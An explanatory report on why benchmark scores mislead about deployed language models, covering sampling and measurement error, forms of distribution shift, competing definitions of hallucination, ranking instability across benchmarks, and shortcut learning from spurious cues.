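# Distribution shift, hallucination and spurious correlation in the evaluation of deployed language models

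## What a test score says about a model in use

Developers and buyers compare large language models using benchmarks, most of which are sets of questions and reference answers that stay the same while the models and their uses change. A benchmark score measures how a model did on those questions, but people mostly read it as a forecast of how the model will do at work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict what a model does in real use. Three problems recur in the research on that gap. The first is distribution shift, where the requests or the facts in real use differ from those on the test. The second is spurious correlation, where the model may pass by using a cue that merely accompanies the right answer. The third is hallucination, where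 the model states falsehoods that the test may not cover, penalise or detect.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and a company then uses it to answer customers. The score is 90%, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 1.9 points either way. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that this margin assumes the questions are a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite population of questions. The margin describes only how much the score would vary from one such draw to another. Even for that purpose, it is too small if the questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, because a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. The paper shows that allowing for such clusters in real test data can make the standard error more than three times as large. At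 three times, the company's margin would be 5.6 points.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two things a score could estimate. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of a longer publication, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider set of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because an estimate of generalized accuracy has to account for chance in which questions were included. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the test, and the company's customers may ask different ones.

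### Three parts of the gap

Write P for the test distribution, the population of questions from which the test's questions come, and Q for the deployment distribution, the population of requests that real users send. Each request x has a correct answer y (or a set of acceptable ones), and the model gives a response f(x). In the standard notation, which Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, also use, a loss L is 0 when the response is right and 1 when it is wrong. The expected error is the average loss over a whole population:

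E(P) = average of L(y, f(x)) over all requests in P

E(Q) = average of L(y, f(x)) over all requests in Q

The company wants to know E(Q). What it has is m, the measured error, here 10%. One more quantity links them: M(P), the error rate that the same answer key, grader and scoring rule would give if the test ran through the whole of P. The gap then splits exactly:

E(Q) − m = [M(P) − m] + [E(P) − M(P)] + [E(Q) − E(P)]

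From left to right, the brackets hold the sampling error, the measurement error and the difference between test and deployment. As an invented example, suppose the test's own grading would find 11% errors across all of P, flawless grading would find 13%, and the model gets 25% of the customers' requests wrong. The gap of 15 points is then 1 point of sampling error, 2 points of measurement error and 12 points from the difference between test and deployment. The margin of 1.9 points covers only the sampling error. A test of 100,000 questions would shrink the margin to 0.19 points but would not reduce the other 14 points of the gap. The parts can also have opposite signs and cancel, so a poor test can give roughly the right number by luck.

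Measurement error comes from wrong reference answers, graders who misjudge a response, and scoring rules that count the wrong thing. SimpleQA, a widely used set of 4,326 short factual questions, has an estimated error rate of about 3% (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026, *HALLUHARD*). If 30 of the 1,000 reference answers in the company's test were wrong, the true number of correct responses could be anywhere from 870 to 930. This range is wider than the sampling margin, and adding more questions of the same quality would not narrow it.

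How well a test score reflects a model's performance in use also depends on the scoring rule. Most users would rather read "I don't know" than a false statement, but plain accuracy gives both a zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, although GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. A scoring rule that penalized false answers more than abstentions could reverse the order.

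### Forms of distribution shift

When Moreno-Torres and colleagues surveyed the field, they found that researchers used the same term for different ideas and different terms for the same idea. They chose "dataset shift" for any case in which the joint distribution of inputs and answers differs between two settings, P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y). They were describing a classifier's training data and the setting where it later works, but their definitions apply equally well to a test and a deployment. Dataset shift has three standard forms.

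In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer to any given input stays the same: P(x) ≠ Q(x), but P(y | x) = Q(y | x). Suppose 90% of the company's test questions are short and clear, and the other 10% are long and muddled. The model gets 95% of the first kind right and 45% of the second, so its test score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90%. If half of customers' messages are long and muddled, the same model gets 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 45 = 70% right in use.

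Prior probability shift is a change in the mix of answers, P(y) ≠ Q(y), while the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same, P(x | y) = Q(x | y). The usual example, which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) also uses, is a disease that causes the same symptoms in two places but is more common in one of them. Such a shift can raise a model's accuracy while making it less useful for its job. Suppose a model sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine, and correctly identifies 82% of the urgent ones and 98% of the routine ones. It scores 90% on a test with equal numbers of each. In a clinic where one message in twenty is urgent, its accuracy rises to about 97%, but nearly a third of the messages it marks urgent are routine, compared with about one in forty on the test.

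Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term covariate shift for cases where the input causes the answer, and prior probability shift for cases where the answer causes the input. Credit card fraud is an example of the first, because the customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Medical diagnosis is an example of the second, because the disease produces the symptoms.

In concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same but the correct answers change: P(x) = Q(x), but P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* gives the example of an article that is local news for one newspaper and world news for another. For language models, the most common cause is time. The correct answer to "Who is the finance minister?", for instance, can change after an election. A reference answer that was right when the test's makers wrote it but is now out of date is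 a case of concept shift, and so part of the difference between P and Q, whereas an answer that was never right is measurement error.

Inputs and correct answers can also change at the same time. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such cases were rarer than changes in only one of the two, and impossible to solve at the time. They are probably not rare for a general-purpose assistant, because new kinds of users and new facts appear in the same month.

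The difference between test inputs and real inputs can be measured. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports that the prompts in two publicly available safety tests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled real users' queries. The paper also points out that, for any test, a result on the test's inputs (P) implies nothing about the inputs in use (Q) without a linking assumption, which is some reason to think that the errors carry over. In the example of long and muddled messages, the assumption would be that the model's scores of 95% and 45% also hold for customers' messages. Someone who knows the mix of messages customers send can then recompute the overall score, unless the test contained no muddled messages and so gave no score for them.

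### Validity and shortcuts

A test's name usually suggests a broader ability than its questions measure. Psychologists use the term validity for how far evidence and theory support a given interpretation of a score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It is reasonable to infer that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much harder to justify the claim that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert, which includes a good deal that olympiad problems don't test. The paper distinguishes several questions that are often confused: whether the test covers the relevant cases (content validity), whether the score agrees with or predicts a trusted outside standard (criterion validity), whether the test captures the abstract ability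 it is named for and only that (construct validity), and whether the result holds in other settings (external validity). On this view, validity depends on the claim as well as the test, so a score too narrow to support a claim about "reasoning" may still be good evidence for a smaller one. That is a sensible correction to the habit of discarding imperfect tests, but it leaves anyone who makes the larger claim to justify it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, warns that where construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

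A test can lose construct validity through spurious correlation, a link between a feature of the input and the correct answer that holds in some data but is not part of the task. A model that relies on this link instead of the ability being tested has taken a shortcut. Because its answers on the test are correct, neither a better grader nor a longer test drawn from the same P would expose the shortcut.

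### Competing definitions of hallucination

Broadly, a hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported. Studies differ on what the statement is checked against. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. In research on summaries, a sentence that the source article did not support likewise counted as a hallucination, even if it was true. As people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the term came to include false statements about the world.

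Two meanings of "hallucination" can conflict. For example, a model reads a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, is asked where he lives, and answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would say the model contradicted its source, while one who studies general question answering would say the answer is true.

The technical labels for hallucinations do not clarify much, because "extrinsic" is used in more than one sense. "Intrinsic" hallucinations contradict the supplied text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a summary that says a US regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine when the article says the regulator approved it. In the literature on summaries, "extrinsic" hallucinations are additions that cannot be verified from the text and may be true, but Cossio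 uses the word for statements inconsistent with the training data or with reality.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, examined how researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. They reviewed 91 papers on text from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title. Of these, 40% counted any factual error, 35% only confident or plausible errors, 21% output unfaithful to a supplied document, and 4% output that contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues want to reserve the word for confident errors, since a reader who sees "I'm not sure, but maybe" has a reason to check. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and uncertainty are different, but only four said their own work had distinguished them.

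Fan and colleagues draw the line elsewhere. They call an output hallucinated when neither the documents in front of the model nor the knowledge it absorbed in training supports it, and they set aside faulty reasoning and stale training data as separate failures. They concede that outsiders can seldom check a claim against training data, so in practice they ask models for citations and check those. The same response can therefore change category from study to study:

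| Response | A hallucination if the term means | Not one if the term means |
|---|---|---|
| A summary includes a true fact that the article lacks | unsupported by the supplied source | false about the world |
| "I'm not sure, but maybe 1987", when the year is wrong | any factual error | a confident error |
| A confident "1 + 1 = 3" | any factual error | a lack of grounding, with reasoning errors set aside |
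| A confident answer that was true when the training data ended | any factual error | a lack of grounding, with stale data set aside |

These choices greatly affect the results. Kim and colleagues asked two fairly small open models factual questions, rephrased the ones the models missed, and sorted those questions by how the models behaved across the versions. Under their definition, 98% of the missed questions counted as hallucinations when every instruction asked only for an answer. The share fell to 68% when they added one instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", because the models then admitted uncertainty on many of the rest. A researcher who counted every missed question as a hallucination would have seen no change.

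Liu and colleagues propose that every study of hallucination state its reference (a document, a database, the real world) and a rule for which reference prevails when they conflict. This would let readers see which hallucination rates they can compare, though it would not end the disagreement over the term. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible, confident falsehoods, and avoid the edge cases in their mathematics by starting from an abstract set of errors.

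### How the problems combine

Distribution shift contributes to the gap through E(Q) − E(P). Hallucination can also contribute through this term, when users ask about topics that the test omits and on which the model tends to invent answers. It also contributes through measurement error, when a grader marks a fluent falsehood as correct or the scoring rule treats it like an abstention. A shortcut is harder to place because it creates no gap by itself. It lowers E(P) and m together, so the score accurately reflects performance on P.

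Suppose the company's test asks about refund periods, and the right answer is thirty days in 90% of the questions. One model reads the policy for each product and gets 90% right. Another has learned to associate "refund" with "thirty days", gives that answer every time, and also gets 90%. The two models remain equally accurate as long as customers ask about the same products in the same proportions. Then the company adds products with a fourteen-day limit, and half of all refund questions are now about them. If the first model reads the new policies as accurately as the old ones, it stays at 90%. The second drops to 45%, because it still gets 90% of the questions about old products right but none of those about new ones, and with each new error it confidently misstates the company's own terms. A grader who knows only the old thirty-day rule would mark those replies correct.

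## How changes in users, questions and facts make a test score misleading

A change in the mix of requests can lower a model's accuracy. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of familiar requests, the routine kind that the test's makers mostly collected, and 60% of unfamiliar ones. If 90% of the test questions are familiar, the model scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. If users' requests are split evenly between the two kinds, it answers 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5% of them correctly. The loss of 14 percentage points is the change in the mix (40 points) multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of request (35 points). A model that was equally good at both would lose nothing, however much the mix changed. Readers can see this risk only if the test's makers publish accuracy for each kind of request as well as the overall score.

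### Reweighting a test to match its users

The standard method for adjusting a score to a known new mix, importance weighting, counts each test question more or less heavily according to how common such requests are in use. If e(x) is the model's error rate on request x, then

E(Q) = Σ Q(x) e(x) = Σ P(x) × [Q(x) / P(x)] × e(x)

The last expression is an average over the test distribution, with each request weighted by Q(x) / P(x). Evaluators can estimate it from a real test by multiplying each question's error by its weight and averaging the results.

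In a test of 1,000 questions, the company's model makes 45 errors on the 900 familiar ones and 40 on the 100 unfamiliar ones. Each familiar question gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and each unfamiliar one gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The weighted errors total 25 + 200 = 225, which gives an error rate of 22.5% and the correct accuracy of 77.5%. The weighted estimate is less precise, with a 95% margin of error of 4.9 percentage points instead of about 1.7, because half of it now rests on only 100 questions.

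When the test has no requests of a certain kind, P(x) is zero for those requests, and the method can only give upper and lower limits on overall accuracy. Suppose a fifth of the customers write in Spanish, the test is entirely in English, and the English requests divide evenly as before. The English requests contribute 0.4 × 95 + 0.4 × 60 = 62 points to the overall accuracy, and the Spanish requests add between 0 and 20. Overall accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 62% to 82%, and adding more English questions to the test would not narrow that range.

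Reweighting can correct covariate shift but not concept shift, because the weights depend only on the inputs. If the correct answers change, the calculation still runs but gives a wrong result. Suppose the company changes its policy on matters that make up a tenth of familiar requests, and the model keeps giving the old answers, all of which used to be right. Its real accuracy falls by another 5 points, to 72.5%. The reweighted score stays at 77.5% until someone updates the test's reference answers, which are as out of date as the model's.

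Real prompts also don't come with labels such as "familiar". Hardly any two are identical, so the company has to estimate the weights for groups of similar prompts, and a poor grouping gives a poor correction. A cruder approach is to measure the overall distance between P and Q and use it to limit how much accuracy can change. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes the classical guarantee that a model's accuracy on two distributions cannot differ by more than a suitable distance between them. One such distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each share. For the company it is (0.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4, provided that the requests within each kind and their answers stay the same. The guarantee is then that accuracy in use lies between 51.5% and 100%, a range too wide to be much use.

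### Shifts among real users

Researchers can measure the size of the shift among real users. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) did so in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a framework they call LENS. They drew on WildChat, a collection of a million queries from people who received free use of OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for sharing their data. The queries include dates and internet addresses, so the researchers could sort the English ones by time, user group and place. They grouped users by when they first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day.

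Each of the study's 192 settings compares two versions of the same model. One was fine-tuned on prompts and answers from one source, such as California. The other, called the "oracle", was fine-tuned on prompts and answers from the source of the test prompts, such as Tokyo, but not on the test prompts themselves. The two sources differ in time in 64 settings, in user group in 56 and in place in 72. The researchers fine-tuned three open models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets of 5,000 or 10,000 prompts, producing 81 fine-tuned models. For each setting and model, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the two versions' responses to each of 100 test prompts and picked the better one or declared a tie.

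To measure the shift, Seegmiller and Preum took 1,000 prompts from each side and computed MAUVE, an existing score designed to compare machine-written text with human text. MAUVE turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar lists into clusters, and compares how each side's prompts are distributed across the clusters. To compare the two distributions, it mixes them in varying proportions, λP + (1 − λ)Q, measures how far each diverges from the mixture, and takes the area under the resulting curve. A score near 1 means the two sets of prompts are hard to tell apart, and one near 0 means they hardly overlap. Random splits of WildChat scored 0.96.

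The table gives the average results for the version trained on the other source. The final column is calculated from the published shares, which add up to slightly less than 100%.

| What differed | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied | Lost, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% | 54% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% | 98% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% | 99% |

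The paper's abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the share of head-to-head comparisons lost, averaged over all the settings, not a fall in accuracy, which the study did not measure. A response can lose because it is a little less thorough, even if everything in it is true. Two equally good models would each lose about half of the untied comparisons. Against that baseline, the effect of time is small, with a loss rate of 54% instead of 50%, while the loss rates for changes in user group and place are close to 100%.

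The time result probably understates how much a model's performance drops as it ages, because the older version and the oracle shared some training data. In one setting, the older version was trained on months 0 to 2 and the oracle on months 0 to 5, so the older version had seen half of the oracle's months. In the comparisons across user groups and places, the two training sets did not overlap.

Even so, a loss rate of 98% is surprisingly high for groups that differ only in when they joined and how much they type. Better training answers in some groups cannot explain it. Every group served as both source and target, so a version trained on better answers would have won when tested on other groups, and hardly any version did. Repetition is a likelier contributor. The researchers read a sample of prompts and found that heavy users often sent variations on one template. An oracle's training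 data, which came from the same people, may therefore have included near-copies of the test prompts, though not the test prompts themselves.

Within each of the three categories, larger shifts tended to go with larger losses. As the delay between training and test grew, for example, MAUVE fell and the loss rate rose. This pattern did not hold across categories, where user groups differed less than time periods but produced twice the loss rate. California and Tokyo, the most similar pair of places, had a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average for time, but the version trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California's. The distance between two sets of prompts can therefore serve as a warning, but estimating the expected loss from it requires results from the same kind of shift.

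Early prompts in the sample tended to be short and casual, such as a request for sentences using the word "impartial", while later ones were longer and full of instructions about format. The sample from Paris includes a prompt in French, although the data was supposed to be English only, so part of the measured distance between places may come from prompts in other languages that the filter missed.

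The study provides only limited evidence about the largest general-purpose models. Their developers train them on far more varied material than 10,000 prompts from one group of users, so they are not fitted to a comparably narrow population. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better with new user groups than the 7-billion one (it lost 89% of comparisons, against 88%), but that range of sizes is too small to extrapolate from. The evidence that the prompts themselves change applies more readily to the largest models, because it concerns what users write, whichever model answers them.

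### Words and judgements that change over time

The words used in hate speech, its topics and people's views of what is offensive all change over time. "Gammon", for example, went from a word for ham to a political insult. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. It scored each year separately using F1, which for hateful posts combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4o had the best average, but its score on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, while its score on the other posts stayed at roughly 0.74 to 0.76. The researchers argue that models rely on older associations between words and hate, and so miss newer ones.

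Their own results suggest a different explanation for most of GPT-4o's decline. A much smaller model, FLAN-T5-small, caught no hateful posts in any year, yet its F1 on harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. If it called everything harmless, as those scores suggest, its F1 equals 2h / (1 + h), where h is the share of harmless posts. That share must then have risen from about 50% to 71%, so hateful posts fell from about half of the sample to 29%. This prior probability shift lowers even an unchanged model's F1 on hateful posts, because false alarms make up more of what it flags, as with the clinic's urgent messages.

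One can calculate from those shares and GPT-4o's two scores that it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both 2017 and 2022, and wrongly flagged about 31% of harmless posts in 2017 and 36% in 2022. If both rates had stayed at their 2017 levels, the change in the mix of hateful and harmless posts would still have lowered its score from 0.76 to about 0.63. GPT-4o also did somewhat worse on the later posts, but only because it raised more false alarms. One can therefore detect a shift from yearly scores without knowing which kind it was. The kind matters because new reference answers help when judgements have changed, while reweighting helps when the mix has changed.

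A second experiment kept the correct answer fixed and changed only the vocabulary. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 pairs of sentences in which one sentence replaces an ordinary word with a recently coined one, such as "doomscrolling", while keeping the meaning, so any change of label within a pair is due to the wording. Six of the 20 models changed their label on more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so on 9.4%. Some models never changed their label, mostly because they gave every sentence the same one. Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring toxic text, changed its label on only 2.9% of the pairs and had the highest F1 of all, 0.71.

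### AI-text detectors on unfamiliar text

The performance of programs that try to tell machine-written text from human writing can fall abruptly. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector based on the small language model RoBERTa on each of four collections of text, then tested each detector on all four. IntelLabs contains peer reviews, FAID contains academic writing, and MAGE and MIRAGE each mix several genres. The table gives the share of machine-written texts that each detector caught while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts.

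| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

The detectors caught between 78% and 99.9% of machine-written texts in the collections they were trained on, and between 3% and 89% in the others. Results depend on how difficult the new material is as well as how unfamiliar it is. The detector trained on MIRAGE did better on IntelLabs' peer reviews than on MIRAGE.

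The summary measure can hide the failure. Researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human one. The MIRAGE detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.92 on FAID, but it caught only 4% of the machine-written texts when it was allowed to wrongly flag at most 1% of the human ones. That limit matters to anyone who must avoid accusing innocent writers.

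In a milder experiment that changed only the subject matter, Shen and colleagues trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten domains and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for every domain. The average detection rate fell to 59%. The detectors were nearly certain about 99.4% of the texts, but only 69% of those verdicts were right. They gave 60% of the human-written texts at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. When the researchers adapted the detectors using ten labelled examples of each kind from the new domain and combined them with the originals, the detection rate rose to 69%.

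A detector trained on one language model's writing seems to work better on another model's writing when the two are similar. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) compared pairs of models by how often a simple classifier confused their writing. In one set of models, the rate of confusion had a correlation of 0.755 with how well a detector trained on one model's writing recognised the other's.

### Whether the ranking of models survives

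A shift in the mix of requests can change the ranking of models as well as lower their scores, and a buyer choosing between models mainly needs the ranking. Suppose a rival to the company's model gets 88% of familiar requests and 84% of unfamiliar ones right. On the test, where 90% of requests are familiar, the rival scores 87.6% and trails by 3.9 points. In use, where half are familiar, it gets 86% right and leads by 8.5 points. The rival is the better choice whenever familiar requests make up less than about 77% of the total. Evidence from real deployments is needed to show how often shifts reverse a ranking in this way.

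The best-known evidence for stable rankings comes from image recognition. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on data like their training data with their accuracy on changed data, such as newly collected photographs or satellite images from later years. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, after a standard statistical rescaling, the models fell close to a straight line on most of the shifts they studied. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and tested on a newer version of it, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation. The newer pictures lowered every model's accuracy, but the models that did better on the original test still did better on the new one. This pattern is known as "accuracy on the line".

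Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. In one task, models trained to recognise tumours in tissue samples from some hospitals were tested on samples from another, where the staining and imaging differed. Among models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%, so it was impossible to tell from the original scores which models would fail.

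A later objection is that the line may itself be a product of averaging. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the changed data for groups of examples on which the relation did not hold, and found groups whose members clearly belonged together. As MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* explains, they trained thousands of models in one setting and searched a second for examples that the best of those models got wrong. They separated out examples that were simply hard to classify. Because the algorithm was looking for failures, the results do not show how common such groups are in ordinary use. Still, a strong overall correlation is poor reassurance for a hospital or a company whose users belong to one of them.

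The 2021 result may also not apply directly to language models, because most of the image models in a given comparison had learned from the same training set, while competing language models are trained on different and often secret data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model's loss on one body of text relates to its loss on another. They found that the training data and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into units) determine the trend, and that model size has little influence. This suggests that a company can expect stable rankings among models trained on similar data, but has less reason to expect them when comparing different developers' products.

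Tests on language models partly support this. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found an average τ of 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs in the same order. Agreement was hardly higher among benchmarks in the same subject, with a τ of 0.55 for mathematics. When the researchers first trained every model on the same training questions for each benchmark, the average rose to 0.76, or 88% of pairs. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement on two mathematics benchmarks with a method that needs no training questions.

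Much of the disagreement therefore seems to arise because some models were trained on more material like a given test than others. That is encouraging for a company that plans to fine-tune whichever model it picks, but a company that uses a model as released still faces the weaker agreement. Even that figure is probably higher than a buyer would see in practice, because the 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters and many of the pairs are easy to order. A buyer usually has to choose between much more similar models.

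Small changes in wording can also reorder models with similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares 15 models under three versions of the instructions. Rewording typically moved a model's overall score by only 0.034, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. The strongest and weakest groups kept their places, but models in the middle often swapped, and the average τ between versions was 0.68. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports that rankings on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, barely changed when the questions were reworded. Rankings were less stable on the reading test SQuAD and the medical test AMEGA, especially after changes to sentence structure. In *Position* (2025), which covers seven small models, success on a single question typically varied by 10 to 50 percentage points between natural phrasings.

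Hatevolution compares fixed tests with changing material more directly, but its sample is too small for firm conclusions. Di Bonaventura and colleagues correlated the models' rankings on four established hate speech tests with their rankings in the two experiments on change. The correlations ran from −0.31 to 0.19, and the researchers concluded that fixed tests are unreliable predictors over time. But with only 20 models, every 90% confidence interval includes zero, and one extends to 0.53. The four fixed tests had an average correlation of 0.36 with one another, and a single correlation of that size would have an interval from −0.02 to 0.65 by the same calculation. The study found no sign that the fixed tests predict performance on changing language, but it could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

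Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ranked 23 open models on four popular common-sense benchmarks and on eight tasks that require related kinds of everyday reasoning, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what someone falsely believes. On average, a model's rank differed by six places between a benchmark and a task, compared with the 7.7 places expected if the two rankings were unrelated. The top three on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically had no more than one model in common.

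Some of that movement is noise. The smallest task has only 31 questions, so a model's score on it has a standard error of up to 9 points. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. WinoGrande, a benchmark on what ambiguous pronouns refer to, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the task on false beliefs, while several benchmarks had negative correlations with a task on what speakers imply. Benchmarks matched to a task by subject predicted it no better overall than the rest. A buyer would have to try several models on the intended task to find out whether a benchmark's ranking applies there.

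## How a shortcut in the data passes for a real ability

A benchmark can also rank a worse model above a better one because its questions contain a cue that reveals most of the answers. Suppose a company's test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a customer qualifies for a refund, and the answer to half of them is "yes". In 950 of the questions, the customer mentions a receipt if the right answer is "yes" and doesn't mention one if it is "no". One model looks only for the word "receipt" and scores 95%. Another applies the company's policy and gets 90% right, whether or not the cue agrees with the answer. Then the company starts telling all customers on its website to mention their receipt. If they all do and half of them qualify, the first model answers "yes" every time and is right 50% of the time, while the second stays at 90%.

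Only the 50 questions out of 1,000 where the cue and the right answer disagree could have shown that the first model relies on the cue. It gets all 50 wrong, but in the overall score these errors look like the ordinary mistakes of a good model.

Few models rely on a cue completely. If a model uses the cue on a share s of the questions, picked at random, and the policy on the rest, its test score is 95s + 90(1 − s) = 90 + 5s. On the changed requests, where the cue agrees with the answer only half the time, its accuracy is 50s + 90(1 − s) = 90 − 40s. Each point gained on the test this way means losing 8 points on the changed requests, and a developer who picks the highest-scoring version picks the one that relies most on the cue.

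### Why a held-out test contains the same cue

Developers usually check what a model has learned with a held-out test. They collect one pool of questions, set some aside at random, and train the model on the rest. This catches a model that has only memorised its training questions, but not one that has learned a shortcut. If the cue agrees with the answer in 95% of the pool, it will agree in about 95% of both the training questions and the test questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that reads only the cue will nearly always score between 93.6% and 96.4%.

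Worst-group accuracy is a more revealing measure. Evaluators group the questions by the cue and the right answer, score each group separately, and report the lowest score. The refund test has four groups: 475 questions with a receipt and the answer "yes", 475 with no receipt and the answer "no", and two groups of 25 in which the cue misleads. The first model scores 100% on the large groups and 0% on the small ones, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The second model's is about 90%, but with only 25 questions in a group, that figure has a margin of error of about 12 points.

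In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT, a small language model, to recognise toxic comments in a public collection that records which of eight demographic identities a comment mentions. BERT's overall accuracy was 92.6%, but its accuracy was 59.0% on the worst of the 16 combinations of identity and correct label.

### Cues in tests of inference

The best-known shortcuts come from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To build large tests, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers' habits made the wording of a hypothesis a clue to its label. For example, one worker contradicted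 a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks by writing that she was not taking money for them. Words such as "no" and "never" therefore signaled contradiction, while an added reason or purpose suggested the neutral label.

The researchers trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without seeing the premises, it correctly labelled 67% of the pairs in one test, SNLI, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of a more varied collection, MNLI, it scored 54% and 52%, compared with 35% for the most common label. In the same year, Poliak and colleagues found that models given only one sentence from each pair did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019).

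A baseline that sees only one sentence of each pair can show that a cue exists, but not that models given both sentences use it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore scored full models separately on the pairs the baseline got right and the pairs it got wrong. On MNLI's main test set, the best model scored 88% on the pairs the baseline got right and 64% on the others. Some of that gap may arise because pairs with an obvious cue are also easier to understand.

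McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models assume that a premise implies any hypothesis made from its words. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it contains the same words. Two narrower versions of this assumption apply when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete clause in it. The first would lead a model to wrongly infer "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced", and the second "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

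In MNLI's training data, the word-overlap rule applied to 2,419 of the 392,702 pairs and gave the right label for 2,158 of them, or 89%. A test of 10,000 pairs from the same source would contain only about seven pairs where the rule fails. McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test of 30,000 pairs, half of which break rules like this one. They trained four models on MNLI, including BERT. All four were nearly perfect where the rules gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% where they didn't, although guessing would have scored 50%. Crowd workers averaged only 76% on HANS, but their accuracy was about the same on both halves.

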